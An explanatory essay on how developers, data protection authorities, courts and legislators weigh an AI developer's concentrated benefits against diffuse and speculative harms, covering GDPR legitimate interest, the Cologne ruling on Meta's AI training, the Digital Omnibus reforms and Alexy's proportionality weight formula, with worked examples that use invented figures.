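# How institutions weigh developers' benefits against AI risks spread across society

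## Concentrated benefits, diffuse harms and the bodies that weigh them

Before an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes into use, somebody has to decide whether its benefits justify its risks. Those benefits and risks often fall on different people. Most of the money from a new model goes to the company that developed it. This profit is a concentrated benefit, meaning a gain that goes mostly to a few identifiable parties. The losses may fall on millions of people who have never dealt with that company, and some of the worst may never happen.

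The developer decides first, when its managers choose what to build, which data to train it on and when to release it. Data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, can rule on whether the company may use people's personal data. Courts hear claims that a system has violated somebody's rights. Regulators set and enforce conditions for an industry, and legislators write the statutes that give these bodies their powers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on 24 AI risks. For most of the risks, the respondents gave primary responsibility both to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them.

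These decision-makers use three kinds of tests. The legitimate interest test, in Article 6(1)(f) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. Proportionality, a standard test in human rights law, requires that a limit on a right has a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and does no more harm than good. Cost-benefit analysis compares all the gains and losses from a decision, in money where possible.

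### Small, widespread and uncertain harms

It is easy to run together three features of AI harms that cause different trouble for anyone applying these tests.

A harm can be small for each person who suffers it. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) gives the example of code generation tools, which sometimes produce bugs and security holes. Someone who uses the resulting software might lose an hour's work to a crash, and hardly anyone would go to court over that.

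A harm that reaches many people can also be serious for each of them. If thousands of employers use the same biased hiring tool, each applicant it wrongly rejects may miss out on a job, and the total harm grows with the number of applicants wrongly rejected.

How uncertain a harm is and how large it would be are separate questions. Kolt cites researchers whose drug discovery software designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons in less than six hours. Nobody knows how likely anyone is to make and use such a weapon with AI's help, but the harm to the victims would be clear and serious if someone did.

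A diffuse harm is widespread but small for each person. A speculative harm is one whose probability is very low, disputed or unknown. The buggy software is diffuse and close to certain, while the chemical attack is speculative and would be severe for its victims. An argument that addresses one kind of harm may not apply to the other. For example, pointing out that nobody is much worse off answers a complaint about buggy software, but not one about a chemical attack.

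### Harm to individuals, groups and society

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts harms by who holds that interest. A biased facial recognition system illustrates the three levels. A person of colour whom the system treats unfairly suffers individual harm. The people of colour who go through the system suffer collective harm, which is the sum of their individual harms. Everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and societal harm damages that interest.

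The distinction is clearer in elections. A campaign that uses personal data to manipulate a voter wrongs that voter and also damages the integrity of the election, in which everyone has a stake. Smuha argues that even if the voter agreed to the use of the data, this would settle little, because it does not protect the people who did not consent but live with the result. Her third example is a public official who relies on an AI system to award benefits or detect tax fraud but cannot judge whether its output is legally sound. A wrong decision hurts the applicant, and the loss of accountability weakens the rule of law even for people who never apply.

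Diffuse harm and societal harm therefore need separate treatment. Institutions can at least try to estimate a diffuse harm by multiplying the loss per person by the number of people, but even a careful sum of this kind leaves out part of a societal harm.

European law in 2021 relied mainly on individuals to challenge harmful practices, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often fail to. They may not know that an opaque system has harmed them, or be unable to prove it (the "knowledge gap problem"). The harm to each person may be too small to justify a challenge (the "threshold problem"). Or they may have given up their protection for a personal gain (the "egocentrism problem"). Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from the conduct of many organisations, so no single one looks responsible. Smuha's argument is conceptual and does not count the harms that go unchallenged.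 She concedes that individual rights sometimes work, as in the Dutch *Urgenda* climate case of 2019, but she thinks they are too unreliable to be the only safeguard and borrows public remedies from environmental law.

### Why the developer does not pay

Kolt claims that developers pay "only a fraction of the costs" of the harm their products cause, which gives them less reason to weigh that harm themselves. The rest is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and Kolt compares it to carbon emissions. The developer of the code generation tool sells it to a programmer, the programmer's firm sells the resulting software to the public, and the public suffers most from the security holes. These end-users may never have heard of the tool, and they have trouble showing that its developer, and not a careless programmer, caused the loss. Each of them loses comparatively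 little, so they struggle to act together. If a flaw is in very widely used software, the damage may be more than any single company or insurer can cover.

Customers could in principle push developers to make tools safer by refusing to buy unsafe ones, but Kolt doubts that they will, since programmers may be unable to judge how secure the generated code is. Competition also discourages caution, because a firm that holds back a model for more testing risks losing ground to a less careful rival. Kolt acknowledges that leading laboratories employ safety teams and have adopted some shared precautions, though mostly against immediate risks. The argument shows the direction of developers' incentives but does not measure how much of the cost they escape.

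The gap is likely to be widest for catastrophes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that firms keep the private gains from frontier development (work on the most capable general-purpose models) but do not factor the costs of catastrophic risk into their decisions about release and scaling. Liability law closes only part of this gap, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, a problem lawyers describe as being judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental liabilities and explains that compulsory insurance can help because premiums turn a remote loss, which the firm would mostly escape, into a regular bill. The firm would otherwise have no reason to buy this insurance.

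*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the same problem as a game between two developers racing towards artificial general intelligence. When deciding whether a system is valuable enough to deploy, a private developer counts its own possible ruin but not its competitor's, so it deploys more readily than a social planner who counts both. In the model, a regulator can correct this by requiring the leading developer to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if the system proves unsafe. The larger the deposit, the more valuable the system must be for deployment to be worthwhile.

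### Why the few organise and the many do not

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained why people usually do not band together against a loss, even when it is large in total. A consumer who would gain from defeating a price rise knows that one more letter or donation will make no noticeable difference, and that if the others win, the lower price will come anyway. So doing nothing is rational, and everyone else in the group can reason the same way, even when they all agree on the aim and on how to reach it.

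Olson allowed that coercion can keep a large group together, as can a benefit that only members receive. The American Farm Bureau grew quickly while its members had priority access to government farm advisers, and shrank once other farmers could get the same help more easily. Small groups have less need for coercion or members-only benefits, because a member with a large stake may find it worthwhile to pay for action alone. Most industries contain few firms, and Olson quotes figures showing that 153 of 421 trade associations in American metal products had fewer than 20 members. A single large firm with its own political interest is in the best position, since it can act without waiting for others.

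*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Technology companies have a very large stake in the laws that govern them, while each voter has a small one, even if the total effect on voters is large. But Olson's own account limits this inference. He held that particular industries win tariffs and tax loopholes, but that business as a whole is a large, poorly organised group that had failed to stop welfare legislation and progressive taxation. By that logic, AI developers should do best on narrow technical rules and worse on questions that divide a whole country.

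The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned the distribution of costs and benefits into a typology of regulatory politics, which he set out in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). According to The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), the basic idea came from Theodore Lowi's 1964 argument that policies determine politics. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, lists Wilson's four cases:

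| | Concentrated benefits | Widespread benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Widespread costs** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

The typology classifies policies, so the same AI model can appear in it twice. A rule that lets the developer go ahead concentrates the benefits on the developer and spreads the harms widely, which is client politics. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) draws on Wilson's earlier work to explain that the beneficiaries in such cases prefer to keep quiet, because publicity might prompt those who lose out to organise. A rule that restrains the developer concentrates the burden on the developer and spreads the benefits widely. It needs what Wilson called an entrepreneur, typically a politician who gains by fixing public attention on an evil that has an identifiable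 culprit or victim. Such rules can pass over the objections of well-organised businesses, as car safety laws did in the United States in the 1960s.

Large groups sometimes win, and there are other reasons to doubt that Olson's logic always holds. The sociologist Pamela Oliver observes in *Paradox of Group Size* that large constituencies such as women and Black Americans have produced far bigger movements than small ones, since they have more resources and more people who might contribute them. Wilson himself thought it much too simple to say that regulated firms capture their regulators. Peter Schuck, whose objection DeLong reports, pointed out that often nobody knows who will bear a policy's costs or receive its benefits, which makes the typology hard to apply to a new AI model.

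Evidence on AI rules is also mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal consultations about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that industry wins by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in public comments. The findings are less informative about the unorganised public, because the study excluded comments shorter than two pages, and individuals had written 8,327 of the 10,452 comments excluded for this reason.

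### The benefits are partly diffuse too

The public also benefits from using AI. Kolt mentions that soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, people used it to help consumers understand standard-form contracts. These gains are small for each user and spread over many, so they have the same political weakness as diffuse harms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would give powerful groups a single place to lobby to obstruct AI. For instance, the few who would lose from AI, such as licensed professionals, could organise to seek a rule that one of their own must review any AI output that competes with their work.

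Regulators can neglect diffuse benefits even when nobody lobbies them. Drawing on Wilson's book, DeLong notes that an official at the US drug regulator worries more about approving another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects, than about the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. Unlike the victims of a bad approval, most people harmed by a bad refusal can't be identified.

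### A worked example

A simple case with invented figures makes it possible to compare the tests. A model earns its developer €400 million a year and is worth another €200 million a year to its users. It also imposes a loss worth €3 a year on each of 100 million people, and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing €5 trillion. Multiplying that chance by the cost gives an expected loss of €500 million a year from the disaster.

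| Item | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Earnings of the developer | +€400 million |
| Value to users | +€200 million |
| Loss of €3 to each of 100 million people | −€300 million |
| Balance if the disaster is ignored | +€300 million |
| Expected cost of the disaster | −€500 million |
| Balance if the disaster is counted | −€200 million |

The model passes by €300 million or fails by €200 million, depending entirely on whether the calculation counts an event that will almost certainly not happen in any given year. The 1 in 10,000 probability is hypothetical. The specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave much higher figures, putting the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of 24 risks even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, though they were judging whole categories of risk rather than one model in one year. The example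 also leaves out societal harm, which can't be captured as a loss per person.

The developer's own accounts show only the €400 million. Suppose it had €50 billion in assets and a court could make it pay for all the harm. It could cover only a hundredth of the disaster's cost, so its expected bill for that would be €5 million a year instead of €500 million. Even after compensating all 100 million people in full, it would expect to keep €95 million, so it would go ahead with a model that costs society more than it brings in. Compulsory insurance at a fair price would stop it, because the premium for the disaster alone would be €500 million, but an insurer able to pay out €5 trillion would be hard to find.

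The people harmed by the model ordinarily lose at most €3 each a year. Together they could spend up to €300 million a year on stopping it without being worse off, but for any one of them, postage for a letter of complaint would use up much of the €3.

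## The legitimate interest test in European data protection law

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it about people. A company that uses this personal data needs a legal basis under the GDPR. Consent is impractical when the data come from millions of strangers' web pages, so developers often rely on the legitimate interest test in Article 6(1)(f). In the regulation, the controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data, and the data subject is the person the data are about.

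Under the test's wording, the data subjects' interests or fundamental rights must override the controller's interest to prevent the processing, so the controller may go ahead if the two sides weigh the same. In return, the controller must do the assessment before processing begins and be able to show the authorities that it meets the conditions.

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, how the test applies to AI models. The authorities had no common position. The EDPB responded that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which contains guidance for the authorities on the three steps of the test but no assessment of any particular model.

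### Interest and necessity

The controller must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and "real and present, not speculative". The EDPB's examples include building a conversational assistant, detecting fraud and improving the detection of security threats. Commercial interests qualify too, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed in October 2024 in a case about the Dutch tennis association. Few developers with an actual product in mind should fail this step, but a company that collected data in case they turned out to be useful would have more trouble.

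The rule against speculative interests applies only to the controller. Data subjects can rely on a harm that may never happen, because the likelihood of that harm is considered later, in the balancing test.

The authority next assesses necessity by asking whether using the data would achieve the purpose and whether a less intrusive method exists. If the developer could reach the same goal with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. The amount of data also has to be proportionate to the goal.

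The outcome depends heavily on how well a less intrusive method has to work. The EDPB speaks of alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but it also quotes a stricter view from a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents. In that case, an Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, argued that an alternative only has to perform adequately, even if the central register is more effective or convenient. A developer that could train a usable but slightly worse assistant on synthetic text would have to do so on the Advocate General's view, but could use people's posts under the "just as effectively" standard.

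### What goes into the balance

If the processing is necessary, the authority weighs the interests of the controller or a third party against those of the data subjects. Data subjects have an interest in controlling their own data, and may face identity theft or damage to their reputation if a model reveals it. They may also benefit, for example through better access to healthcare or education. Such benefits count in the developer's favour, but the EDPB does not treat them as decisive by themselves.

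Processing data on a large scale counts against the developer. When judging how severe the risks are, authorities may consider the total volume of data, the volume per person, the number of people affected and whether they include children. The EDPB warns that web scraping without enough safeguards can have significant effects on individuals because it indiscriminately collects data on so many people. It adds that large-scale scraping may make people feel watched and censor themselves. This effect comes close to a societal harm, although the EDPB describes it as a risk to each person's freedom of expression.

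Authorities should also consider how likely the later consequences are, given the developer's precautions. For a generative model, these precautions could include controls against deepfakes, disinformation and phishing. An unlikely harm therefore still counts in the balancing test but carries less weight, and a developer can reduce that weight further by making misuse harder.

The test also considers what people could reasonably expect. This depends partly on whether they published the data themselves, had any relationship with the developer, or even know that the data are online. A line in a privacy policy does not by itself show that they expected the use. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the CJEU accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override the interests of users who did not expect such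 extensive use of their data, particularly if they were children.

If individuals' interests seem to outweigh the developer's, the developer can still add safeguards to change the result. These count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests replacing names with fake ones, leaving out websites that object to scraping, and filtering personal data from the model's output.

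None of these factors has a unit or a fixed weight, so two authorities could follow the opinion faithfully and still disagree about the same model. For example, an authority knows that a model trained on data about 100 million people raises more concern than one trained on data about 100,000, but not whether it raises a thousand times more.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

A German court applied the test to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, five months after the opinion. Meta had announced in June 2024 that it would train its language model on users' public posts, but postponed the plan after regulators and consumer groups objected. In April 2025 it set a new start date of 27 May for training on the public posts, comments, photos and videos of adult users in Europe, and on their interactions with its AI. The Irish authority reviewed the revised plan and recommended changes. It did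 not forbid the training, but told Meta to report in October on how well its safeguards worked.

On 12 May, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction limited to the public material. The Cologne Higher Regional Court rejected the application on 23 May, the day after the hearing, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reported. In this interim procedure, the court made only a summary assessment, and Meta only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not. The judges also could not refer questions to the CJEU. The interim ruling is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but full proceedings could still end differently.

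The court readily accepted Meta's interest as legitimate. Meta had described an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help plan holidays and draft text suited to regional customs, and it was about to begin training.

Necessity was more contentious. The consumer association argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's interactions with the AI, and that it had to justify every data point. The court replied that if legitimate interest can support AI training at all, the requirements cannot be impossible to meet. It saw no sufficiently reliable alternative in the evidence. Scraping the wider web would have intruded further on people's rights and would not have supplied the regional material Meta wanted. Meta had also removed some identifying details from the data.

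For the balance, the court separated the data by who had posted them and when:

- **Users' own posts from 26 June 2024 onwards.** This was the starting date Meta had originally announced, so users should have expected the training. That was enough for Meta to win, even though the court accepted that its AI served mainly commercial purposes.
- **Users' own older posts.** Meta had not shown that users could have expected this use. But they had about six weeks to object, or could make their posts private, and the court considered these remedies effective.
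- **Data about other people.** Someone who appears in a friend's public photo cannot object on the friend's behalf, and Meta offered no objection for the accounts of schools, clubs and companies. The court accepted that these people could not protect themselves, but thought the interference with their rights was fairly slight.

The court expected little new harm from disclosure because the public posts were already visible to anyone and open to search engines. It acknowledged that a model may memorise and reproduce personal data, but thought that information about one person tends to get lost in a very large training set. The size of the dataset therefore helped Meta, although under the EDPB's guidance it counts against the developer. Both points can be true, because a larger dataset can lower the risk to each person while exposing more people to it. The court relied on the risk to each person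 and did not work out the total risk across everyone affected.

It also gave Meta's interest extra weight because the European legislator, in the AI Act, had set the goal of a leading role for Europe in safe and trustworthy AI. It left disinformation, manipulation and other harms from the model's later use out of the balance, saying that they were not sufficiently foreseeable and that people could take action over them separately. The balance therefore included a hoped-for benefit to Europe but not these possible harms to the public. Leaving them out is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's position that authorities should consider how likely such consequences are.

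The appeal to innovation also does little to distinguish acceptable uses of data from unacceptable ones, because almost any AI training could serve European leadership. Meta could also have asked for consent more easily than a web scraper could. It told its users by email and in its apps that they could object, and it could have used the same messages to ask whether they agreed. Many would probably have ignored the question, so whether their data was used would have depended on the default.

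### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, unless an exception applies. The Cologne court was sure that Meta's dataset would contain some sensitive data. Under CJEU case law, the ban covers a whole dataset that contains even one sensitive item if the controller collects the data together and cannot separate the items.

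The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" covers sensitive facts they post publicly about themselves, but not what they post about others. For data about other people, the court held that the ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data. It borrowed this idea from a 2019 CJEU judgment on search engines. It argued that a literal reading of the ban would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data, which the legislator could not have wanted.

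This is the weakest part of the ruling. In earlier cases, the CJEU had rejected the argument that Article 9 applies only to controllers who are looking for sensitive information. The Cologne judges did not follow those cases because they concerned personalised advertising and online sales of medicines. The comparison with search engines is also strained, since a search engine can remove a link on request, but the court accepted that data are difficult to delete from a trained model. Someone whose relative mentions their illness in a public post may not know that there is anything to ask to have removed. The judges recognised the uncertainty and left open the possibility of referring the question to the CJEU in the main proceedings.

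In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig also rejected an application to stop the training, brought by the Dutch foundation SOMI. It found that the matter was not urgent and did not need to decide whether the training was lawful, so its ruling does not support the Cologne court's reasoning. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that Meta had already started training on 27 May, and sees the Cologne reasoning as a guide for any company that wants to train AI on its customers' data.

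### Objecting before and after training

When a controller relies on legitimate interest, data subjects have a right under Article 21 to object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests. This reverses the default in Article 6(1)(f), which allows the processing unless the data subjects' interests override the controller's.

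The right to object works best when people use it before training. Afterwards, the model's parameters may still reflect their data, and the developer has already benefited from using it. Meta told the Cologne court that it would exclude late objectors' data from future training runs, so that the information would gradually fade from its models. That reduces the problem for later versions but does not remove the data from the current one.

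The EDPB recommends safeguards that address this timing problem. A developer could wait between collecting data and using it, and let people opt out without giving a reason. It could also let people report cases where a model reproduces their data, then test methods for making the model unlearn that data. These measures are voluntary unless the GDPR requires them in a particular case.

Anonymisation limits the test further. If the developer can show that running the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation. The EDPB concludes that even unlawful training should then not affect the lawfulness of using the model, though the authorities can still act on the original breach. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain them through queries.

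An objection also protects only the objector's data and does not address societal harm. Many people will never object, for the reasons Smuha gives. Those who suffer a small data harm can claim damages, but they first have to prove the harm.

### Who is left out

Under Article 6(1)(f), the interests of third parties can support the use of personal data, so a developer may cite the benefits of its assistant to customers. But the only opposing interests the article mentions are those of data subjects. The EDPB asks authorities to consider the risks both to people whose data was used in training and to people whose data the model processes in use, but it has no category for people in neither group.

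A pensioner might lose her savings to a phishing email that a criminal wrote with a language model. The developer may never have held any data about her. Her loss is an argument for safeguards against fraud, which the EDPB recommends, but the developer's balancing test does not count her own interests. The same is true of a translator who loses work to a model trained on other people's texts, and of most victims of a chemical attack planned with AI.

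The test covers only risks to the people whose data is used, because data protection law exists to give people rights over information about them. It is not a general licensing system for dangerous technology, so a developer that used no personal data would not have to pass the test, however harmful its model was. A favourable result shows that the model's benefits outweigh the risks to those people, but it is sometimes misread as showing that they outweigh all the model's risks.

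### The worked example

The invented model from the first section brings in €600 million a year. It also causes a loss of €3 a year for each of 100 million people, and a possible disaster adds an expected loss of €500 million a year. If the cost of the disaster fell evenly on the same 100 million people, each would face an expected loss of €5 a year from it, for a total of €8.

The figures show what happens when only data subjects count, although the legitimate interest test isn't a calculation in euros and the example puts no price on privacy. The table compares the whole €600 million in benefits with both kinds of loss, assuming that an authority accepts both as consequences of using the data.

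| People in the training data | Small losses counted | Expected disaster losses counted | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | €90 million | €150 million | +€360 million |
| 75 million | €225 million | €375 million | €0 |
| 100 million | €300 million | €500 million | −€200 million |

The model is equally dangerous in every row, but it passes the test comfortably if the developer used data about 30 million of the people at risk and fails if the developer used data about all of them. At 75 million the two sides are equal, which is enough for the model to pass.

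Objections can help a model pass this test. If the developer had data about all 100 million people and 26 million of them opted out, the remaining data subjects would face expected losses of €592 million, and the model would now pass. The 26 million would have protected their data, but their other losses would no longer count in the balance unless the model processed their data again when in use.

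Under the Cologne court's approach, the disaster does not count because it arises from the model's later use. The model would pass the test in every row by at least €300 million, even if the court attributed all the small losses to training.

### A special rule for AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The new Article 88c would have recognised the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that the processing would still have had to be necessary and pass a balancing test. Controllers would also have had to minimise data, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object, whereas the right to object under Article 21 depends on a person's particular situation.

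On this reading, the article would have changed less than its supporters and opponents often suggested. The EDPB already accepted that building an AI assistant can be a legitimate interest. The commentary *Digital Omnibus* argues that the practical gain for companies would be limited because the outcome would still depend on assessing each case. Others wanted the article for the certainty it would bring. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting it together with an exception for sensitive data that turn up incidentally in AI training.

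The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, issued Joint Opinion 2/2026 that February. According to Agence Europe (2026), they favoured recognising legitimate interest for AI if the law added safeguards. Member states were less convinced. In comments published in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected that the proposal threatened the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a controller uses. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped Article 88c in a draft of 15 April.

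The idea soon came back in a weaker form. *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported that a draft of 21 May again mentioned legitimate interest for AI. Denmark still complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without Article 88c it was hard to see any real simplification for AI. Industry groups made a similar complaint in September, after the Council had moved the point to a recital, an introductory passage that helps to interpret a law but creates no rule by itself. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) warned that countries might interpret the recital differently.

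By then the Irish government was chairing the Council's negotiations. In *KI* (2026), noyb, a privacy organisation led by the lawyer Max Schrems, attacked a leaked Irish proposal to restore a full article. It saw the proposal as placing AI companies' profits above fundamental rights. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Their position contains the provision under a new number, Article 88bis.

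Commentators disagree about how the new article would affect the balancing test. noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, with no material safeguards. Critics quoted in Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) also called the plan a blanket permission. But Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summarises the core of the article as allowing controllers to use personal data for AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). If the final law keeps the reference to Article 6(1)(f), the natural reading is that that provision's other conditions would also apply. A developer would still need to show that the processing is necessary, and data subjects' interests could still override its own.

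Schrems's statement is more cautious than noyb's headline claim. He says AI companies' profits would "typically" trump privacy, which is a strong presumption that allows exceptions. Even a presumption would matter, because the test has no fixed weights and a court that already leans towards innovation would have another reason to do so.

noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. It points out that the Council added references to Article 21 and to controllers' general duty to comply with the GDPR, both of which apply anyway. If those references are all that remains, the Council has given up the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. People would be back to objecting on grounds relating to their particular situation, which is difficult for someone whose only complaint is that a company used their data along with everyone else's.

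The Council's position is not yet law. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft by the European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees that largely preserves existing safeguards for data subjects' rights. The political camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero. Parliament still had no position on 25 October, when *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported on the Council's text. Cornelißen expects Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a common text. Until that text takes effect, the present version of Article 6(1)(f) continues to govern AI training.

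## The proportionality test in human rights law

The legitimate interest test does not cover a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written phishing email, unless the developer used her data. Human rights law protects everyone within a state's jurisdiction, so she could in principle rely on it, but it binds states, not the company that built the model.

Courts use proportionality to decide whether a state may limit a right such as privacy or free expression. Once someone shows that the state has interfered with a right, the state has to justify the interference in four stages. A measure that fails at any stage is unlawful.

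### The four stages

Murray, in *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI*, argues that states should work through this reasoning before they deploy a system, rather than only after somebody sues. The paper's example is live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist.

The court first asks whether the state has a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. Few states fail this step, but a vague aim causes problems in the later steps. Murray considers "preventing crime and protecting public order" too broad, because it describes nearly all police work. A court can assess a more specific aim, such as finding people with outstanding arrest warrants as they pass through one part of a city.

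The next step is to check suitability, meaning whether the measure can help achieve the aim at all. Cameras will find few wanted people if the police have only poor photographs of them, or if those people rarely go near the cameras.

Necessity depends on whether a less intrusive measure would work about as well. For example, officers looking for a wanted person could visit places the person often goes or talk to relatives. Murray thinks a state may also argue that AI saves staff time when it does work officers already did, such as comparing a traveller with a passport photo. He would not allow that argument when AI gives the police a new power, such as tracking people across a whole city, because there is no earlier use of staff time to compare.

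The last stage is balancing in the strict sense. A measure may serve a proper aim, work well and have no less restrictive alternative, but still harm the right more than the aim justifies. For example, preventing murder can justify more surveillance than detecting petty theft.

### The duty to protect people from companies

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. People cannot sue an AI developer there, so their complaint has to be that a state failed to protect them from the developer. *Rethinking rights in social media governance* (Griffin, 2023) describes the same division in the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, under which companies have a moral responsibility to respect rights and states have a legal duty to protect them, including by regulating companies.

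In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), a case about night flights at Heathrow Airport, the European Court of Human Rights explained how this duty works. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life and the home, and a state can breach it by failing to regulate private industry properly. In such cases the court asks whether the state struck a "fair balance" between the individual and the community, usually without going through the four stages one by one.

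The court also allows the state some freedom of judgement, called the margin of appreciation. The margin is wide for general economic and social policy, because national authorities have a democratic mandate and know local conditions better than an international court. It is narrower when, for instance, criminal law intrudes on someone's sexual life.

This arrangement suits developers. They do not have to justify their profits to the court, because the state defends its own policy and can present those profits as part of the national economy. If the state restricts developers instead, they can invoke their own rights. Griffin describes two cases in which the CJEU weighed copyright against users' privacy and freedom of expression, and the companies' freedom to conduct a business, and ruled that hosting platforms did not have to check every upload for illegal material. A developer facing a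 ban can easily show a direct loss, whereas people exposed to a small or uncertain harm may struggle to show that it affects them.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make the final stage more precise. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from the rule that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He expresses the comparison as a fraction:

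Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The top line describes the right that the state restricts, and the bottom line describes what would suffer without the restriction. The result, Wᵢ,ⱼ, is the weight of the restricted right in the case at hand.

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| I | Intensity of the interference | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| W | Abstract weight: how important the principle is apart from this case | 1, 2 or 4 |
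| R | Reliability of the evidence | Reliable 1, plausible ½, not evidently false ¼ |

A restriction is disproportionate if the result is above 1 and justified if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, the legislature may choose. For example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that compulsory health warnings interfered only slightly with tobacco producers' freedom to pursue their profession, while the health risks of smoking were serious. With equal abstract weights and reliable evidence, the result is 1 (slight) ÷ 4 (serious), so the warnings were clearly justified.

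Suppose a government wants to ban an AI model because it might help somebody cause a disaster. The abstract weights are equal and cancel out. The ban would deprive the developer and users of a moderate benefit, and the evidence for that loss is reliable, so the benefit scores 2 × 1 = 2. The disaster would be serious, but the evidence for it is of the weakest grade, so the harm scores 4 × ¼ = 1. The ratio is 2 ÷ 1 = 2, so the ban is disproportionate. If the evidence improved to "plausible", the harm would score 2, equal to the benefit, and the legislature could choose whether to ban the model.

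The same arithmetic gives the heaviest restriction that a state could impose to prevent a serious harm, assuming that the cost of the restriction is certain:

| Evidence of the serious harm | Score of the harm | Heaviest restriction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 4 | Serious |
| Plausible | 2 | Moderate |
| Not evidently false | 1 | Light |

Alexy applies this reasoning to the German ban on cannabis. The Constitutional Court upheld the ban although it found the legislature's view of the dangers only plausible. Under his formula, the Court must therefore have considered the ban at most a moderate interference with liberty. For AI, the table implies that weak evidence of a potential disaster could justify a light duty, such as reporting test results, but not a ban on release.

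The formula has no term for the number of people affected. A loss of €3 that is certain to happen is light and scores 1, whether it falls on a hundred people or 100 million. A court could get round this by treating the harm as damage to a collective good, such as public health in the cannabis case, and grading it as moderate or serious because so many people suffer. But the formula has no rule for how many light harms make a moderate one.

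The basic version of the formula also has only three grades of uncertainty, so a contested 1 in 10 chance of disaster and a contested 1 in 10,000 chance could both receive ¼. Strictly speaking, R measures the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the harm. If excellent evidence showed that a disaster was extremely unlikely, a court would have to allow for the low probability when grading the intensity.

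In the worked example, the invented model costs society €200 million a year more than it brings in when the disaster is included. The formula gives a less definite answer. The benefit might score 2, the disaster 1 and the €3 losses another 1. Alexy leaves open how to combine more than two principles, but if a court added the two harms, they would tie with the benefit. A disaster ten times as expensive would produce the same tie, because "serious" is already the top grade.

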